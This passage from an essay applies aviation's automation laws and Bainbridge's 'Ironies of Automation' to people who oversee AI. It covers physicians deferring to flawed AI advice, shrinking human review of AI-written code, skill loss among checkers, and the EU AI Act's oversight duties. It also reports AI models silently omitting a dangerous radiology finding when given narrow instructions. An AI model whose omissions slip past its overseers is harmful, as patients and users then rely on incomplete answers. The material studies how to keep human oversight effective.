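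In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) reported answers from pilots who had found their own ways to stay alert. One treated the automation like "a bad copilot" when it was changing modes, and another always assumed that it would fail to level off at the right height. Several called out every mode change so that the other pilot would look too. Bhana observed that pilots were most vigilant where they thought the automation was prone to error, which fits Wiener and Curry's account of unreliable equipment.

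### Complacency or distraction?

Distraction can also stop people from watching a machine, and a crash that Wiener and Curry described shows how hard it can be to tell the two causes apart. On a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were preparing to land at Miami when the light that confirms the landing gear is safely down did not come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, with the autopilot flying, while the crew looked into the problem. The captain and first officer took the light fitting out to check the bulb and had trouble putting it back together.

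While the crew worked on it, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow, descending spiral from 2,000 feet. A chime sounded to warn of the change in altitude, and a radar operator in Miami who had seen the descent asked the crew an ambiguous question. The altimeters were working, but nobody in the cockpit noticed the descent before the aircraft flew into the Everglades.

The crew were certainly distracted, since they were all absorbed in another problem. They may also have been complacent, if they had stopped checking the altitude because the autopilot had always held it before. We can't tell from the crash, because nobody knows how often they would have checked on an ordinary night. A researcher could separate distraction from complacency by varying the autopilot's past reliability and the crew's other work independently. If only the other work affected how often crews checked,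 distraction would be enough to explain the missed descent. If crews with the same work checked less often after the autopilot had performed well for a long time, that would be evidence of reliance on it, but Moray and Inagaki would still want to know whether those crews were checking too little.

The 1993 experiment suggests that distraction and complacency often occur together, since the volunteers neglected the gauges only when they had other work. Design also matters. Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots could fail so "gracefully" that crews did not notice until the aircraft was in serious trouble. On a Pan Am Boeing 707 cruising over the Atlantic at 36,000 feet, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A disengagement that nobody could overlook would have helped both crews, whether they were distracted or complacent.

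## Do the laws hold for people overseeing AI?

People outside aviation began reading the laws soon after Aviation Week printed them. Vice likened them to a next chapter of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The journalist William Langewiesche discussed them in a 2014 magazine article on Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. In 2016 the economics writer Tim Harford used Law 19 to argue that automation in general tends to replace small, common problems with large, rare ones.

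AI researchers usually start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" rather than Wiener's laws. Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, argued that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and with monitoring, which they do badly, while taking away the everyday work that kept them skilled. This argument is about the condition of the person who has to catch errors, rather than the size of the errors that get through, which is the subject of Law 19.

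In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Sellen and Horvitz draw most of their aviation lessons from Bainbridge. They also cite Wiener and Curry's 1980 paper, but not Wiener's laws. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the phrase "Oversight degrades the overseer" to summarize Bainbridge's point.

Applied to people who check AI output, Law 19 and Bainbridge's argument together amount to four claims: AI removes routine slips, the errors that remain are rarer or harder to see, the person checking has less reason to look for them, and that person gets less practice at the work. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

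### Doctors checking AI advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from the AI system CORA along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

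The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with AI help. Over 736 decisions, wrong answers fell from 215 to 128, which fits the claim that AI removes routine slips. But 23 of those 128 were new errors, on questions the physicians had answered correctly by themselves.

The study also found that CORA's errors were harder to spot when a cited passage seemed to support them. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no cited passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A wrong answer with a plausible source is a little like TEEPE, the misspelling that matched a real waypoint.

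These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not deliberately vary the quality of the citations, so the questions may account for part of the gap. The study also counted every wrong answer equally, so it can't show whether the new errors are more harmful. It therefore supports a weaker version of Law 19, in which errors become fewer but some of the new ones are hard to spot.

Other experiments suggest that doctors' resistance to bad advice varies a great deal:

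- *Lung pathology.* For *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI in a randomized crossover trial. They did worse with AI in only 0.6 percent of observations. One reason is that the AI was seldom wrong, in 120 of 5,264 cases. Pathologists adopted its mistake and came to harm by the study's strict definition in 12 cases, a tenth as many as the AI got wrong.
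- *Mammograms.* *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent, and that of the most experienced from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

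The radiologists' results are an example of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. The experimenters planted far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so the results show how strongly people can defer to a machine they trust, but not how often this would harm patients.

### Programmers checking AI-written code

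Programming provides a longer record of what happens to checking once AI does most of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double each engineer's output of code changes. The company reached that goal after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review spread from 19 to 84 percent of changes.

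This looks more like overload than complacency. Reviewers had twice as much to read, and they do not seem to have relaxed because a machine had written the code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9 percent more comments.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people at 224 organizations typically reviewed AI-assisted code changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But reviewers also wrote less about changes made without AI. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 percent for other changes. There is therefore good evidence that people look less closely, but weaker evidence that they do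 so because they trust the AI.

Less human review did not visibly lower quality at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

This is good evidence that AI did not fill the company's software with obvious faults. A reversion is a fairly good sign that a change broke something soon after release. But developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide that undoing it is the best repair. Reversions don't reveal security holes that nobody has found, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. They also don't reveal faults that developers repair by writing more code, and the search for later bug fixes was too coarse to find all of these.

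By the study's estimate, reversions per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold, so there were more faulty changes to undo even though they made up a smaller share of the total. A misplaced button and a day-long outage also count the same, so the number of reversions can't be used to test Law 19's claim about large errors. Software errors can lie dormant, like a wrong waypoint, and some may have surfaced after the study ended, only ten months after the company set its goal.

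### Keeping the ability to check

The claim about loss of practice has the longest history in aviation. 99% Invisible's podcast episode *Children of the Magenta (Automation Paradox, pt. 1)*, which featured Langewiesche, reported that the captain of Air France 447 had logged 346 hours in the previous six months but had controlled the aircraft for only about four of them. Langewiesche thought this had left the crew unprepared to take over.

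The closest evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of several clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After the clinics introduced the AI, doctors' detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was not a controlled experiment, and the patients or the doctors' effort might also have changed.

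Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, asked how an organization should decide how much of this skill to keep. In their model, an organization uses people and an automated checker together. The better the checker is, the less extra human skill improves results while the checker is working, so a cost-conscious organization pays for less practice. This happens even if its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of any errors. The table shows their simulation results for three checkers of increasing quality.

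| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The best checker still reduces errors overall. Averaged over a long period that includes failures, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the worst misses 15 percent. During failures alone, the organization with the best checker misses more, at 41.3 percent compared with 23 percent. Law 19 describes much the same tradeoff. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so they show that the tradeoff can happen, but not how large it is in any real organization.

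Retraining people after the checker fails would come too late for the first decisions. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and has to make four decisions, one per period, before new training takes effect. It must start at about 1.37 to still be at 1 for the fourth decision, because 1.37 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is roughly 1.

Gan and Gan propose setting a detection target for periods when the checker is unavailable, then testing whether people can meet it. Testers would plant known errors among verified work. They would also record false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan model the rest of the scheme on US rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must pass an annual operating test and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, or complete 40 supervised hours if they fall short. People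 who check AI would likewise do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular unaided tests, and return under supervision after a lapse.

This would take up time that the AI was supposed to save. According to the paper, an organization can sometimes manage with little or no reserve of human skill, for example if it can safely suspend the service or has a second, independent checker. It can also tolerate more false alarms during a failure. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases initial detection with the best checker from 21.5 to 50.6 percent, with no extra training.

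### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in education or criminal proceedings, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable those people to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

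Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no EU law before the AI Act that explicitly named a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough. Automation bias also depends on how an employer organizes the work and on the overseer's own motivation, but the duty to enable awareness falls only on the provider. That duty would also be difficult to enforce, because proving that an overseer had deferred too much would often require a regulator to know the right decision, which is unknown in many cases.

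A medical trial supports their doubts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received AI advice containing errors with physicians who received error-free advice. In what appear to be the trial's results, reported by the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians who saw flawed advice scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9 percent, although they had studied AI's weaknesses and were free to ignore the advice. The trial included no untrained physicians for comparison, so training may still have helped somewhat.

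Another article of the Act requires the organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that it doesn't specify how overseers should keep that competence once AI does the routine work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a broader criticism by Ben Green, who in 2022 surveyed 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safe. On that view, a duty of awareness could do harm if it led regulators to believe that somebody was catching the errors.

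### Where the cockpit analogy weakens

Airline pilots are better prepared to oversee machines than most people who check AI. In the United States, they must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly within the past 90 days. Airlines also train crews on simulated faults, so that they practice diagnosing problems as well as flying. A doctor or programmer may be highly qualified, but seldom has to pass a test in catching an AI's mistakes. This difference suggests that the laws could apply more strongly to AI than to aircraft.

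Pilots also have instruments built for monitoring. An altimeter gives the crew a reading that does not come from the autopilot, and they can compare the aircraft's path with a flight plan. The physicians who used CORA had to judge its answer from passages that CORA had selected. Someone who gives an AI agent an open-ended task may have no plan detailed enough to compare the result with. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that a person can keep prompting an agent and approving its actions while paying only superficial attention to details that need human judgment.

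More fundamentally, an AI system can introduce errors of its own, by giving a wrong answer to a good question or leaving out something vital. Wiener's "dumb and dutiful" flight computer mostly carried out people's typing mistakes, which an error-evident display could expose.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) demonstrated such omissions with 64 written radiology cases. Each contained a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. Four AI models reported the dangerous finding almost every time when asked for all clinically significant findings, but in only 8 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. All four are older models, and in wider tests one flagship model consistently reported the dangerous finding even when the request was narrow. But an overseer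 who read a report that omitted it would find a competent answer to the question and no sign that anything was missing.

People who check AI have one advantage over pilots, which is that they can often stop and take their time. A programmer can run tests before releasing a change, and a doctor can ask a colleague, whereas the crew near Cali had seconds to respond to the final warning. Much of this advantage disappears if an AI agent acts immediately or produces more work than anyone has time to read.

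### Should a machine do the checking?

All of this assumes that a human check is worth preserving. In 1980, Wiener and Curry considered reversing the roles so that the computer would monitor the pilot. Sellen and Horvitz note that spelling and grammar checkers work this way. With AI, one machine could also check another, leaving people out of routine checking.

Some medical evidence favors AI working alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to an AI model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians and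 AI together did not reliably beat AI alone.

The counts from Chanda and colleagues show how a human check can lower accuracy. The physicians kept 31 correct answers when CORA was wrong, but they also kept 61 wrong answers when CORA was right. In a few other decisions, they abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have scored about 87.5 percent instead of 82.6 percent. A human check improves on the machine only if people correct more answers than they spoil, and as the machine gets better there are fewer left to correct.

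But these studies used exam questions and written cases, which someone had already reduced to the relevant facts. In a clinic, doctors also have to notice which facts are relevant. Average accuracy also counts a disastrous error the same as any other. A human check that reliably caught disastrous errors might be worth some loss of accuracy, but none of these studies measured whether human checks do so.

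A second machine can catch some of the first one's errors. In 24 of Shin's scenarios, a separate AI critic with an open-ended brief restored every finding that the first model had left out. The critic could do this because it did not have the first model's narrow instructions. But two machines that share a flaw can miss the same error, and Gan and Gan point out that a human reviewer and an AI can also miss the same error if they both rely on the same faulty reference.

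Sellen and Horvitz accept that a machine may make some diagnoses more accurately than a person, but would still keep a person in charge because someone has to be accountable for the result. That person does not have to recheck every answer. Gan and Gan want organizations to test the automated checker regularly on new cases from current work, because a checker can become less accurate when the work changes, with no sign that it has failed.
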